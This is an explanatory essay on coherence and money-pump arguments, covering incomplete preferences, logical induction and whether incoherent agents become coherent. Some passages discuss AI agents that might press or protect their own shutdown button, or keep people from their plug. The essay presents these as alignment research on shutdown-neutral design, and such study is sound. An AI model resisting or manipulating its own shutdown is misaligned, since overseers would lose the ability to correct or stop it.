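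An agent that follows the rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even where its preferences alone would permit it to. Petersen proves this first for agents that know which choices are coming, and then for agents that have probabilities for chance events along the way. In the second case, the proof for an agent that picks the plan that looks best at each point also requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The proof for an agent that uses backward induction doesn't require this. The theorems assume stable preferences and precise probabilities, but only a weak form of transitivity, which rules out any cycle that contains a strict preference.

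Given these results, the agent has little to gain from Wentworth and Lorell's contract, because the rule already prevents it from choosing a course of action when another is predictably better by its own preferences.

Surprises are harder to deal with. Suppose the woman thinks she has a single choice between the egg and the album, and takes the album. Then she learns she can swap it for the egg by paying a fee. An extended version of Petersen's rule forbids her to take something worse than what she knowingly passed up, so she has to keep the album. If she had faced this choice first, she could have picked either option. Her earlier choice has in effect closed a gap in her preferences, which Petersen calls trammelling.

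He proves that surprises don't cause trammelling if they bring no new outcomes, at least when chance plays no part. If they do bring new outcomes, he shows that trammelling is limited, provided that the options fall into separate classes such that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. The agent can then always arbitrarily choose at least one option from each class.

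Ordinary gaps don't meet this condition. After five fees, the egg scores 0.5 and −1.5, and the woman prefers the album. She can therefore compare the egg minus five fees with both the egg and the album, but she can't compare the egg with the album, so the options don't fall into separate classes. A more basic result of Petersen's still applies to her. If her preferences are transitive, she can still choose freely between unranked options as long as she prefers no other option to any of them.

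In an exchange about *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that the agent picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. That would close the gaps in its preferences at once instead of gradually. Petersen replied that what an agent chooses is different from what it could have chosen. If the woman picks the album when she could have had the egg and a dollar, we can't infer that she prefers the album, because she might take the egg and the dollar next time. His post compares such an agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, even though it didn't prefer the hay to the water.

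They were partly asking different questions. An observer who watches the agent carry out one plan may well find a utility function that fits everything it does, as Wentworth expects. To discover that the agent leaves some options unranked, the observer would have to return it to the same starting point several times, or improve one option slightly and see whether the agent's choices changed.

The difference matters for Thornley's proposal to design artificial agents that have no reason to cause or prevent their own shutdown. He suggests giving them gaps in their preferences between courses of events in which they shut down at different times. Wentworth worried that an agent might settle on a plan that involved pressing or protecting the shutdown button and then stick to it. Petersen agreed that gaps alone wouldn't prevent this, but said the proposal relies on further requirements for how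 the agent chooses.

### Starting with gaps

An agent that hasn't yet formed a view about the egg and the album can form one later by deciding how much weight to put on each utility function. If the money function gets weight *w* and the memory function 1 − *w*, the two options are worth

egg: 3*w* + 1(1 − *w*) = 1 + 2*w*

album: 1*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 − 2*w*,

so the egg wins if *w* is more than a half and the album wins if it is less. Whatever the weight, the egg still beats the egg less a fee, because both functions already agreed on that. So the agent keeps every preference it started with, which an agent with a cycle can't do.

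A new agent may also satisfy completeness more easily than it seems. Gustafsson suggests that to prefer X to Y is to be disposed to rank X higher if one compared them. He compares this to a calculator, which has a procedure for adding any two numbers and doesn't store every sum. An agent with a procedure for ranking any two options would have complete preferences in this sense before it had compared any. On this view, the woman has a gap in her preferences only if she would still have no ranking after comparing the options.

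This leaves the problem of telling whether someone is undecided only for now or permanently. *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* treats a person as indecisive between two options if and only if she would strictly prefer to postpone the choice. That definition fits someone who expects another week's thought to help, but it would miss someone who has thought for years, expects to learn nothing more, and sees no point in waiting.

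An agent can also fill its gaps one at a time, as choices arise, but it has to check each new preference against the ones it already has. Suppose that on Monday the woman decides that she prefers the album to the egg. On Tuesday she has forgotten this, and decides that she prefers the egg minus a fee to the album. Since she also prefers the egg to the egg minus a fee, she now has a cycle, and is open to the pumps that work on cycles. If nobody ever offers her the egg or the album, she need never decide between them.

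## Whether an incoherent agent has reason to become coherent

Money-pump arguments rely on the assumption that we can tell an incoherent agent from a coherent one. In 2018 Rohin Shah argued that we can never do this from behaviour alone, because every possible way of behaving maximises some utility function. If so, an agent could become coherent without changing anything it does.

### The robot that only twitches

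Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. We can define a utility function that equals 1 if, in every situation, the robot makes the movement it in fact makes there, and 0 otherwise. A situation here means everything that has happened so far, so no situation occurs twice. The robot achieves the highest possible utility, and we could define such a function for any other movements it might have made. We could also do this for a machine that always takes the option labelled "A", and for the pizza eater who pays a penny to go around her cycle.

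Shah was attacking the argument that advanced AI systems will be coherent, that coherent systems maximise expected utility, and that systems that maximise expected utility pursue goals, possibly at our expense. The twitching robot maximises expected utility but isn't trying to achieve anything. If someone unplugs it, it doesn't resist, and its behaviour then fits a utility function that assigns 1 to stopping at that moment. A robot that wanted to twitch for as long as possible would be more worrying, because it would have a reason to keep people away from the plug. Advanced systems may well pursue goals, but predicting this requires a further premise, such as that people will want to build machines that get things done.

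The AI researcher Richard Ngo developed the problem further in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms apply to a single moment, but predictions about machines concern a series of real choices over time. To apply the axioms to such a series, we must decide what counts as an outcome, and Ngo considers two possibilities.

If we treat the whole history of the universe as a single outcome, then no series of choices is incoherent, for the reason Shah gives. Including history in the outcome is sometimes reasonable. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. She ends up where she started with less money, but the airline hasn't exploited her, because she wanted to spend some time in Paris.

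Or we could treat a snapshot of the world at one moment as an outcome. Someone who pays for three taxi rides and ends up in the city she started from then looks incoherent, as she should. But so do people with sensible goals. An author might want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years, and there may be no single snapshot with enough evidence to tell whether that happened. A musician might want to play a whole song, not just play the last note and falsely remember the rest. Strictly speaking, even the taxi passenger never returns to the same snapshot, because she is older and remembers the rides.

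In everyday life we ignore such details. If you refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, most people will think you inconsistent, although the second time you also remember refusing. Ngo concludes that to say anything about behaviour, we must sort outcomes by the features that humans consider important, and no theorem requires a machine to sort them that way. He would rather stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and talk instead about goal-directedness, which is openly subjective. He later added that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he still stood by the overall argument.

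### Giving coherence some content

Whoever can change the robot can decide which outcomes count as the same, without relying on a theorem. Developers care about how much money it spends and where it takes its passengers, and nobody cares about the exact sequence of its twitches. If we treat histories that differ only in that sequence as the same outcome, no utility function can single out the sequence the robot produced. The robot may still fit a utility function that rates every outcome the same, but then it would also have to be indifferent to money, damage and its own survival, and people who worry about AI don't have that kind of machine in mind.

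Once we have fixed the outcomes, we can also test choices the agent would not otherwise have faced. A single journey reveals only one decision at each point. If we offer the taxi passenger each pair of cities separately, in different orders and on different days, and her choices still form a circle, the Paris explanation becomes much less plausible. These tests don't help if whole histories count as outcomes, because Shah's utility function can include an entry for every test.

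*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, suggests another way to give the idea content, which is to ask whether thinking in terms of utility is the most efficient way to predict the system. Most people can predict a chess program better by asking what they would do if they wanted to win than by working through its code by hand. A program that prints "twitch" over and over is enough to predict the robot. A program that modelled the whole world and calculated which movement had the highest utility would be longer and no more accurate.

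Shah replied that many people without technical training understand their laptops best by imagining that they have goals, and that those people needn't worry that their laptops will take over the world. Another commenter noted that to apply the test to a proposed AI system, we would have to work out how the system behaves, and by then we could probably tell directly whether it would deceive us.

### Conflict inside the agent

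Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but she thinks this matters less than Shah suggests. A behaviour can become less likely without becoming impossible. Suppose that 40 out of 100 automated shopping assistants waste money by going in circles, and that half of those 40 later stop. A customer is then half as likely to get one that goes in circles, even though no theorem rules such assistants out.

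She also argues that coherence constrains behaviour when combined with what is going on inside the agent. Her example is an assistant that arranges a gym membership for you. It agrees to pay $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for a membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. You now pay $6 a week and can't go to the morning classes, or to the gym in the daytime at all.

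An observer can find a utility function that fits this behaviour. Perhaps the assistant likes agreeing to things, or wants to prolong its conversation with the gym's sales program. But suppose it actually wants you to have a membership, to have a better one, and to keep your money, and it weighs these wants differently in each comparison. Then it is giving away $52 a year and getting nothing it wants in return. If it can notice this and change, it probably will, and its behaviour will change too.

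Grace compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying a chat. The other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea, and neither person will give in. The cars look the same from the outside, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple inside settles the argument.

It is hard to say what a preference inside a machine would be, and Grace acknowledges that it isn't obvious such things exist. She suggests that something inside an agent may count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. This definition still relies on behaviour, though in many situations instead of one, and we still have to decide which outcomes count as the same. An engineer who has written three explicit weights into the gym assistant can look them up and see that they conflict. In a system without such weights,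 it may be much harder to tell conflicting preferences from unusual ones.

### Three sources of pressure

An argument can make an agent coherent only if something responds to the losses the argument describes. Grace identifies three ways this could happen. The agent may reform itself, as the gym assistant would. The process that produces the agent may make it more coherent, through deliberate design or by selecting for success. Or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. Grace concentrates on self-reform and expects the other two to work similarly, but she says she hasn't thought them through.

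A designer can have reason to change an agent even if the agent's own preferences don't conflict. Suppose your shopping assistant consistently values red balls at $15 on Tuesdays and $10 on other days. These preferences fit a utility function that takes the day into account, so the assistant has no internal reason to change. But if you turn down a red ball at $13 and the assistant then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you together have spent $2 more than you needed to, which gives you a reason to alter the assistant.

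*Agency and Coherence*, an openly speculative essay, describes how selection could work without anyone intending it. In its example, simple replicators respond to their surroundings with random reflexes. Some turn one situation into a second, the second into a third, and the third back into the first. A few have reflexes that never form such a cycle. If those reflexes lead to a situation that helps these few reproduce, they will become more common. At first, incoherent replicators lose only when they stumble into a trap, but once coherent ones are common, they can seek out the incoherent ones and exploit them.

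But coherence can slow an agent down more than it helps. A commenter on the essay compares a coherent agent that takes one unit of time per step with an incoherent one that takes 0.99 units but makes a mistake on 1% of its steps. If the incoherent agent wins whenever it makes no mistakes, its chance of winning a race of *n* steps is 0.99ⁿ. This is about 50.5% for 68 steps and just under 50% for 69, so the incoherent agent has the advantage in races of up to 68 steps. The calculation doesn't apply if other agents exploit the incoherent agent's mistakes, but such agents have to evolve first.

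Grace doesn't know how strong any of these pressures are. They have evidently not been strong enough to make humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, and people still make the Allais choices. She is careful not to conclude too much from this, because computers have quickly learned to do things that took biological and cultural evolution far longer, and it may be easier for a machine to alter itself. Other pressures may also have favoured apparent incoherence in humans, for instance if hypocrisy is useful to social animals. AI Impacts adds that the arguments apply only to something with preferences that its own choices could frustrate. A system without such preferences may have no internal pressure to become coherent, however its behaviour looks.

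Grace guesses that pressure to become coherent, where it exists, also makes agents more goal-directed. If two people want to drive to different places and keep swapping seats, they won't get as far in either direction as one of them would alone. Becoming more coherent would remove some of this waste and leave the agent's aims mostly unchanged. She thinks it would rarely produce something like Shah's robot, because few agents start out wanting anything close to one exact series of twitches.

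### An apple worth one dollar and two

So far we have assumed that an agent that discovers a loss has a reason to avoid it. Grace mentions in a note that she isn't sure of this. Going by its own preferences, an incoherent creature might not want to become coherent.

Suppose a woman is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2, however many apples and dollars she has. She will therefore buy or sell an apple at either price. A trader can make her two offers:

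| Trade | Change in apples | Change in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| She sells an apple for $1 | −1 | +1 |
| She buys an apple for $2 | +1 | −2 |
| Both together | 0 | −1 |

She has lost a dollar through two trades that she considered fair. If she sells two apples for $1 each and buys one back for $2, she loses an apple and no money. With a little credit, she can get to any combination of apples and dollars. To change her holdings by *a* apples and *d* dollars, she buys −(*a* + *d*) apples at $2 each and sells −(2*a* + *d*) apples at $1 each, where a negative number means the opposite trade at the same price. For example, to end up one apple and one dollar richer, she sells two apples for $2 each and buys three for $1 each.

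Since she was indifferent at every step, it seems that she should be indifferent between where she started and wherever she ended up. The objection that she is now a dollar poorer relies on one of her preferences, for more money over less, and ignores the two that led her to make the trades. The pizza eater can make a similar defence. She lost a penny through a series of swaps that she was glad to make, and she can ask why the loss should count against the swaps rather than the other way around.

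If the woman is indifferent between all these holdings, a coherent price for apples is worth no more to her than her two incoherent ones. She could just as reasonably add a third price of $3. Similarly, in classical logic, any statement follows from a contradiction. But people who contradict themselves about one thing don't usually believe everything, and people with slightly inconsistent preferences don't usually think that all outcomes are equally good. Whatever stops them from drawing these conclusions may also give them a reason to become coherent.

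### What could count as a reason

An agent's incoherence may affect only part of what it cares about. Yudkowsky relies on this in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a page on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment. The taxi passenger has circular preferences between cities but a coherent preference for money. After three $50 rides, she is back in the same city with $150 less, and she can see that this is worse without consulting her preferences between cities. AI Impacts gives an example that doesn't require a separate preference for money. A person has circular preferences between apples, pears and quinces but would rather have any fruit than none. The money she loses would have bought more fruit, so she has missed out on something that is good according to all her preferences.

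A stubborn passenger might not accept this. She was willing to pay $50 for each move, so her preferences between cities are also preferences about money, and taken in sequence they imply that she is better off after the third ride. To trust the direct comparison instead, she needs a principle, such as that a comparison between two situations that differ only in money is more reliable than a chain of comparisons between situations that differ in several ways. Most people would probably accept this principle, but it isn't among the preferences we gave her, and an agent could lack it.

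The incoherence may also spread to other goods. If the woman with the apples thinks a loaf of bread is worth exactly $2, it is also worth both one apple and two apples, so bread now has two prices as well. The same goes for anything else she is willing to buy and sell. She can protect something like a wedding album by refusing to trade it, and she can limit her losses by spending no more than a dollar a day on fruit. These precautions are much easier than revising her preferences, and they weaken whatever reason she had to do so.

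An agent may also have preferences about its own preferences. The woman may hate the thought of a trader leading her in circles, or want her preferences to fit together. Either would give her a reason to become coherent that doesn't depend on how she values the lost dollar. Grace observes that people do notice conflicts among their preferences and try to resolve them. But Gustafsson's coffee drinker, whose preferences form a cycle because she can't detect small differences in sweetness, may like her preferences as they are.

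Outside pressure can change an agent that has no reason of its own to change. A developer who wants to save $52 a year can rewrite the gym assistant, even if the assistant's preferences give it no grounds for complaint. But not all outsiders want the agent to change. The gym profits from the assistant's confusion, and the fruit trader profits from the woman's two prices, so both would prefer to leave things as they are.

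### One cycle, three repairs

Suppose the agent does want to reform. Its preferences may not tell it how. The pizza eater can remove her cycle by reversing any one of her three preferences:

| Preference she reverses | New ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| mushroom over onion | onion, pineapple, mushroom |
| onion over pineapple | pineapple, mushroom, onion |
| pineapple over mushroom | mushroom, onion, pineapple |

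Each repair gives her a different favourite. She could also reach one of the other three possible rankings by reversing two preferences, or become indifferent between all the toppings.

She can't use her current preferences to choose a repair. Suppose that after the repair she will get one slice of her new favourite. She currently prefers onion to pineapple, so she would rather become an onion lover than a pineapple lover. Likewise, she would rather become a pineapple lover than a mushroom lover, and a mushroom lover than an onion lover. Her preferences among the repairs form the same cycle as her preferences among the toppings.

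A fixed rule would settle which preference she gives up, but the result might depend on chance. Suppose she reverses the preference behind whichever swap brought her back to where she started. If she began with mushroom, the last swap was from onion to mushroom, so she ends up ranking onion first and mushroom last. If she began with onion, she ends up ranking pineapple first and onion last. If she began with pineapple, she ends up ranking mushroom first and pineapple last. In each case, she ranks last the topping she happened to be served first. Another rule would be to give up her weakest preference. If she would pay five cents for onion over pineapple, three for pineapple over mushroom and one for mushroom over onion, she would give up her preference for mushroom over onion wherever she began.

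Repairing one cycle can also create another. Suppose there is a fourth topping, pepper, which she prefers to onion but likes less than pineapple or mushroom. She now has three cycles: the original one, one in which she prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to pepper and pepper to onion, and one that runs through all four toppings. If she reverses her preference for mushroom over onion, she removes the original cycle but creates a new one, in which she prefers onion to mushroom, mushroom to pepper and pepper to onion. The other two cycles remain, so she still has three. If she reverses her preference for onion over pineapple instead, all three cycles disappear, and she ranks the toppings pineapple, mushroom, pepper, onion. An agent that fixes problems as they come up, without looking at the rest of its preferences, could take much longer to become coherent than one that looks at them all.

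Inconsistent prices allow even more repairs. The woman with the apples could settle on any price from $1 to $2. If she chose $1.20, she would sell an apple for $1.50, but if she chose $1.80, she would buy one for $1.50. Grace expects reformed agents to resemble their former selves. Someone who was unsure whether a red ball was worth ten blue ones or fifteen would probably settle on about twelve and wouldn't develop an unrelated desire. This resemblance narrows the possible repairs but doesn't determine which one an agent will make. Grace writes that the right way to correct incoherent preferences is "not obviously well defined or existent", and that what an agent does will depend on its design.

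The form of an incoherent agent's preferences also affects how it might become coherent. Grace suggests that such an agent might have a list of comparisons between pairs, a set of rules about what to do in each situation, or noisy feelings about its options together with some prohibitions. The pizza eater has a list, so it would be natural to reverse a single comparison. An agent with rules might add an exception, and one with noisy feelings might average them. Even if all three began by making the same circular choices, they could end up with different utility functions, so an observer who knew only those choices couldn't predict what they would eventually want.

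### Sufficiently optimised agents

Yudkowsky claims on Arbital that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent to us. Optimisation here means any process that keeps changing a system to improve it by some standard, such as a programmer correcting mistakes, a training procedure, natural selection, or the system's own attempts to improve. Such a process can work without using coherence theorems, as long as it detects particular losses, such as $150 spent on taxi rides that end where they began, and removes the behaviour that caused them.

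The argument doesn't require the agent to be coherent at the start. Yudkowsky describes "a path from incoherent non-advanced agents to coherent advanced agents" as people or processes apply more optimisation. Even an agent that is just a shifting collection of drives may notice that it is wasting money and try to do something different, or its programmers may notice if it doesn't.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect the agent to end up perfectly coherent. Suppose someone asks a system how likely a mathematical statement is to be true, and it answers 30%. Later someone asks how likely it is that both this statement and a second one are true. The second statement turns out to be a useful step towards proving the first, so the system answers 60%. These answers conflict, because two statements can't be more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. An observer can spot this afterwards, but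 Yudkowsky claims that people won't be able to predict any large violation in advance, since the system can find and correct any violation that they could find with little effort.

An agent can appear coherent in this sense and still have many cycles. Suppose it has a strict preference between every two of 1,000 goods. Those goods form about 166 million trios. If one trio in 100,000 is a cycle, the agent has more than 1,600 cycles, but someone who checks 1,000 trios at random has a 99% chance of finding none. Treating the agent as coherent works well for that observer, but a trader who knew where to look could still exploit it.

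Arbital lists several ways in which the prediction could fail. Some forms of incoherence may do so little harm that they aren't worth even a small amount of computation to remove. A process might be good enough to produce a highly capable system but leave one kind of incoherence in place, though the system would also have to leave it there when improving itself. Developers might make a system powerful by running a fixed set of algorithms on enormous amounts of hardware, and prevent it from modifying itself or building other agents. There might be something better than probability theory and expected utility that no one has discovered. Yudkowsky therefore advises developers not to let a system's safety depend on its becoming coherent, unless they have further safeguards.

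Optimisation suggests an answer to Ngo's question about outcomes, which also applies here. A process that rewards a system for saving money treats two histories as equivalent if they leave the system with the same amount, so the process will tend to remove cycles that cost money. It won't remove a cycle among options that differ only in ways it doesn't measure. If a company trains an assistant only to keep spending down, the assistant may stop paying for pointless upgrades but still keep changing its mind between memberships that cost the same.

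The word "sufficiently" makes the claim hard to test. If a capable machine paid for circular taxi rides, a defender could say that it hadn't been optimised enough. To rule out this reply, we would need to measure optimisation without looking at coherence, for example by the amount of training or success at unrelated tasks. We could then take a system that starts with cyclic preferences and see whether the cycles become rarer as the measure rises.

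## Logical induction: a reasoner that starts inconsistent and converges

The laws of probability require a reasoner to be certain of every mathematical truth. Suppose the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7. Any statement implies a mathematical truth, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. A statement can't be less probable than one that implies it, so a coherent reasoner must be as sure that the digit is a 7 as that 1 + 1 = 2. A reasoner who hasn't calculated the digit and gives it a one-in-ten chance of being a 7 is incoherent. A bookmaker who has calculated it can take the reasoner's money, so anyone who doesn't know all of mathematics fails the test in the Dutch book theorem.

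*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) weakens the test by limiting which bookmakers count. It then constructs a reasoner that passes the weaker test, although its beliefs about mathematics start out incoherent. The paper models only beliefs, so "incoherent" here means breaking the laws of probability.

### Prices for unproved statements

Each day, the reasoner sets a price between 0 and 1 for every statement in a formal language. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the price serves as the reasoner's probability. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems. By day *n*, for example, it might have listed every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most *n* characters. The reasoner can see this list, but it has to set prices for many statements long before a proof appears.

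A trader is a program that reads the prices so far and places orders to buy or sell shares. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*². The reasoner must accept every order at its own prices.

Suppose the reasoner gives a price of 0.6 to "the 87,653rd digit of π is even" and also 0.6 to "the 87,653rd digit of π is not even". A trader can sell it one share of each:

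| | Digit is even | Digit is not even |
|---|---|---|
| Trader receives for both shares | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Trader pays on "even" | $1.00 | $0 |
| Trader pays on "not even" | $0 | $1.00 |
| Trader's gain | $0.20 | $0.20 |

If both prices were 0.4, the trader would buy both shares and again gain 20 cents. It doesn't need to know anything about π.

A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay within some limit. To judge this, Garrabrant and colleagues value the trader's shares under every combination of true and false sentences that basic logic and the theorems proved so far allow. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. If the two prices stayed at 0.6 forever, the trader could collect 20 cents a day and exploit the reasoner. But if the reasoner corrected them after ten days, the trader would have gained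 only $2, which the criterion permits.

Other contradictions take longer to exploit. Suppose the reasoner prices "the digit is a 3" and "the digit is a 7" at 0.6 each. Until the list of theorems rules out both being true, a trader that sells one share of each for $1.20 might have to pay out $2. If it sells a pair every day, its possible losses grow by 80 cents a day until the proof arrives. After that, it can owe at most $1 on each pair, including those already sold, so it gains at least 20 cents per pair. Its possible losses are therefore bounded, and if the prices never change, it exploits the reasoner.

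### How the algorithm sets prices

The algorithm has to guard against all efficient traders, but there is no way to tell in advance which programs are efficient. So it pairs every program with every possible time limit, and treats a program that overruns its limit as placing no order. On day *n* it considers the first *n* traders on the resulting list.

The algorithm gives each trader a budget, shrinks any order that might take the trader's losses beyond it, and ignores a trader that may already have lost that much. The budget a successful trader would need isn't known in advance, so the algorithm includes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on. It then adds all their orders together into one pooled trader, giving each copy a weight that halves for each step down the list of traders and for each extra dollar of budget.

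Finally, the algorithm looks for prices at which the pool can't make a significant profit. One way to adjust prices is to raise the price of anything the pool would buy and lower the price of anything it would sell, keeping all prices between 0 and 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the pool buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't profit no matter what turns out to be true. The algorithm tries one set of fractions after another until it finds prices close enough to these that the pool can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day *n*.

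Suppose the pool contains a single trader, which adds up the prices of "even" and "not even". If the total is above 1, it sells shares of each equal to the excess. If the total is below 1, it buys shares of each equal to the shortfall. At 0.6 and 0.6, it sells 0.2 shares of each, so the adjustment lowers both prices to 0.4. It then buys 0.2 shares of each, and both prices return to 0.6. Repeating the adjustment would make the prices alternate forever, so the algorithm searches for suitable prices instead. It could choose 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.9 and 0.1, because both pairs add up to 1 and this trader's trades depend only on the total.

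Brouwer's theorem requires small changes in prices to lead to small changes in orders, so traders must follow this rule. For example, a statement might be true if and only if its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought a share at any price below 50 cents and sold one at any other price would leave the algorithm with no stable price. Under the rule, a trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between.

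The pool's total gain is less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or $1. The budgets and weights also limit the pool's losses from traders who lose money to $2 in total. So if any trader on the list could gain without limit, the pool would too. The pool can't, so no trader can, and the reasoner is therefore a logical inductor.

### Convergence and coherence in the limit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's price for each statement converges to a fixed value. If the price kept moving from below 0.4 to above 0.6 and back, a trader could buy a share each time the price was low and sell it when the price was high, gaining at least 20 cents per round and never holding more than one share.

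"Logical Induction" also proves that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. The price of every theorem goes to 1, and the price of every statement the axioms refute goes to 0. If two statements can't both be true, the limiting price of "one or the other" is the sum of their limiting prices. If any of these failed, a trader could profit from the difference again and again, just as it could from "even" and "not even".

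A reasoner could get every theorem right in the limit by giving each statement a probability of 0 and changing it to 1 when a proof turns up. A logical inductor does better by learning patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and the inductor assigns a probability to each possible output for each input. For large enough *n*, its three probabilities for the *n*th input will add up to almost 1 by day *n*, even if the program would take centuries to run. Similarly, if no efficient method can predict distant digits of π, the inductor will learn to give each of them about a 10% chance of being a 7.

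Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many unproved results from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust new ones that he couldn't prove himself.

A logical inductor can also recover from unjustified certainty. The man who gives zero probability to smoking being dangerous can never change his mind by conditioning. But a logical inductor's price for a statement that the axioms don't refute has to settle above 0. If the price kept falling towards 0, a trader with $1 could buy a share for 50 cents, another for 25 cents, another for 12.5 cents and so on. The trader would risk only that dollar, and would own an unlimited number of winning shares if the statement were true.

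### What the theorems leave open

A logical inductor can be wrong about everything for a long time. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it remains a logical inductor if you change its prices on finitely many days. For example, you could set every price to 0 on day 23, or on each of the first million days.

The algorithm in "Logical Induction" is incoherent every day and becomes coherent only in the limit. On any given day, it gives a price above 0 to only finitely many statements. There are therefore infinitely many statements for which it prices both the statement and its negation at 0, although the two prices should add up to 1.

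There is also no general way to calculate how long a logical inductor will take to become nearly certain of a theorem. Suppose a computable formula gave, for any statement and any confidence level below 1, a day after which the statement's price would stay above that level if the statement were provable. We could then find out whether any statement was provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and the other for a confidence level and a day after the formula's date when the price was not above that level. An unprovable statement's price settles below 1, so one of the searches would always succeed. But no program can determine, for every statement of arithmetic, whether it is provable, so no such formula exists.

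This argument doesn't rule out good estimates for particular kinds of statement, but the theory doesn't provide them. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) says that effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs still have to be developed. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm also doesn't select which statements to work on, so it may use its time on statements irrelevant to any decision.

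The prices start out incoherent, but the procedure that corrects them works perfectly from the first day. It applies basic logic correctly, keeps exact accounts for every trader, and always finishes its search for prices, however long that takes. A person with the same early beliefs but no such procedure might never become coherent. The model therefore shows that a reasoner doesn't need coherent beliefs at the start, but it assumes the reasoner has a reliable way of correcting incoherent ones.

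### From beliefs to choices

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) report in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* that a logical inductor can't be turned into an agent simply by giving it a utility function and having it maximise expected utility, because the agent would need sensible beliefs about what would happen if it took an option that it doesn't take. They develop a separate theory of how an agent with limited computing power should learn to choose.

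Their agent faces one decision after another. Each time it picks an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has access to a set of hypotheses, which are efficient programs that recommend an option and promise a reward for taking it. The theory makes two demands:

- In the long run, the agent's estimates must not be higher on average than the rewards it receives.
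- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested its advice and found that it doesn't deliver. On the tests, the running total of rewards minus promises must fall without limit.

For example, if a hypothesis predicts 0.8 and following its recommendations yields 0.5 on average, the running total falls by an average of 0.3 per test and reaches about −30 after 100 tests. The agent may then keep rejecting the hypothesis, as long as it still tests the hypothesis occasionally.

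In one example, the agent chooses between a sure amount *x*, which varies from round to round, and the value of a distant binary digit of π, which is either 0 or 1. Under standard decision theory, the agent should calculate the digit, but this may take far more computation than it can do. One hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and promises exactly *x*. The reward always matches this promise, so the agent must eventually estimate at least *x*. Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises slightly less than a half. If the agent can't predict the digits, choosing them yields a half on average, so its estimate must also be at least about a half. The agent's rewards must match its estimates. To earn that much, it must, in almost every round, take the sure amount when *x* is above a half and the digit when *x* is below.

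Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent by holding an auction in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder makes the choice, pays its bid and collects the reward. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, so one that runs out of money eventually gets another chance.

The theory doesn't require coherence. Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether they could change its requirements to imply coherence in Garrabrant's sense. They do prove that an agent's average reward will be at least *L* over the long run if, in each round, it can efficiently identify an option that guarantees at least *L*. This protects it from schemes that extract money at a steady rate. But an agent can keep losing money forever while its average loss per round goes to zero. If it loses a penny in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it will have lost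 11 pennies after 1,024 rounds and 21 after about a million.

The agent learns how much reward to expect and which options bring it, but not what to value, since the rewards come from outside. It also considers only the reward for the current round. Suppose a trainer gives it 0.6 for every swap in the pizza trades and 0.5 for every refusal. It will learn to swap pineapple for onion, onion for mushroom and mushroom for pineapple, and to keep going around the cycle. If the trainer gives it less for swapping than for refusing, it will learn to stop swapping. Whether its choices become coherent depends on the rewards as well as on its ability to learn.

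In some cases, requiring an agent to know everything from the start leads to a contradiction. Suppose an agent can take either a sure 0.5 or a box that contains 1 if the agent's program takes the sure amount in this choice, and nothing otherwise. If the agent knew it would take the sure amount, it would know that the box contained 1, and would take the box instead. But if it knew it would take the box, it would know that the box was empty. So no agent can both know what is in the box and always choose the better option. An agent that meets the requirements set by Oesterheld and colleagues instead learns that it gets nothing whenever it takes the box, and settles on the sure 0.5.

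### Measuring incoherence

If no one can say when a reasoner will become coherent, it matters whether getting closer does any good. Answering this requires a measure of incoherence. *Measures of incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 2002) starts with the amount that someone is sure to lose. But this amount grows with the size of the bets. A trader who sells one pair of shares at 0.6 each gains 20 cents, while a trader who sells 100 pairs gains $20 from the same beliefs. So the paper divides the sure loss by a measure of the size of the bets.

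The result depends on how one measures the size of the bets. When both prices are 0.6, the reasoner can lose at most 60 cents on each share, or $1.20 in total, and its sure loss of 20 cents is a sixth of that. The trader can lose at most 40 cents on each share, or 80 cents in total, and 20 cents is a quarter of that.

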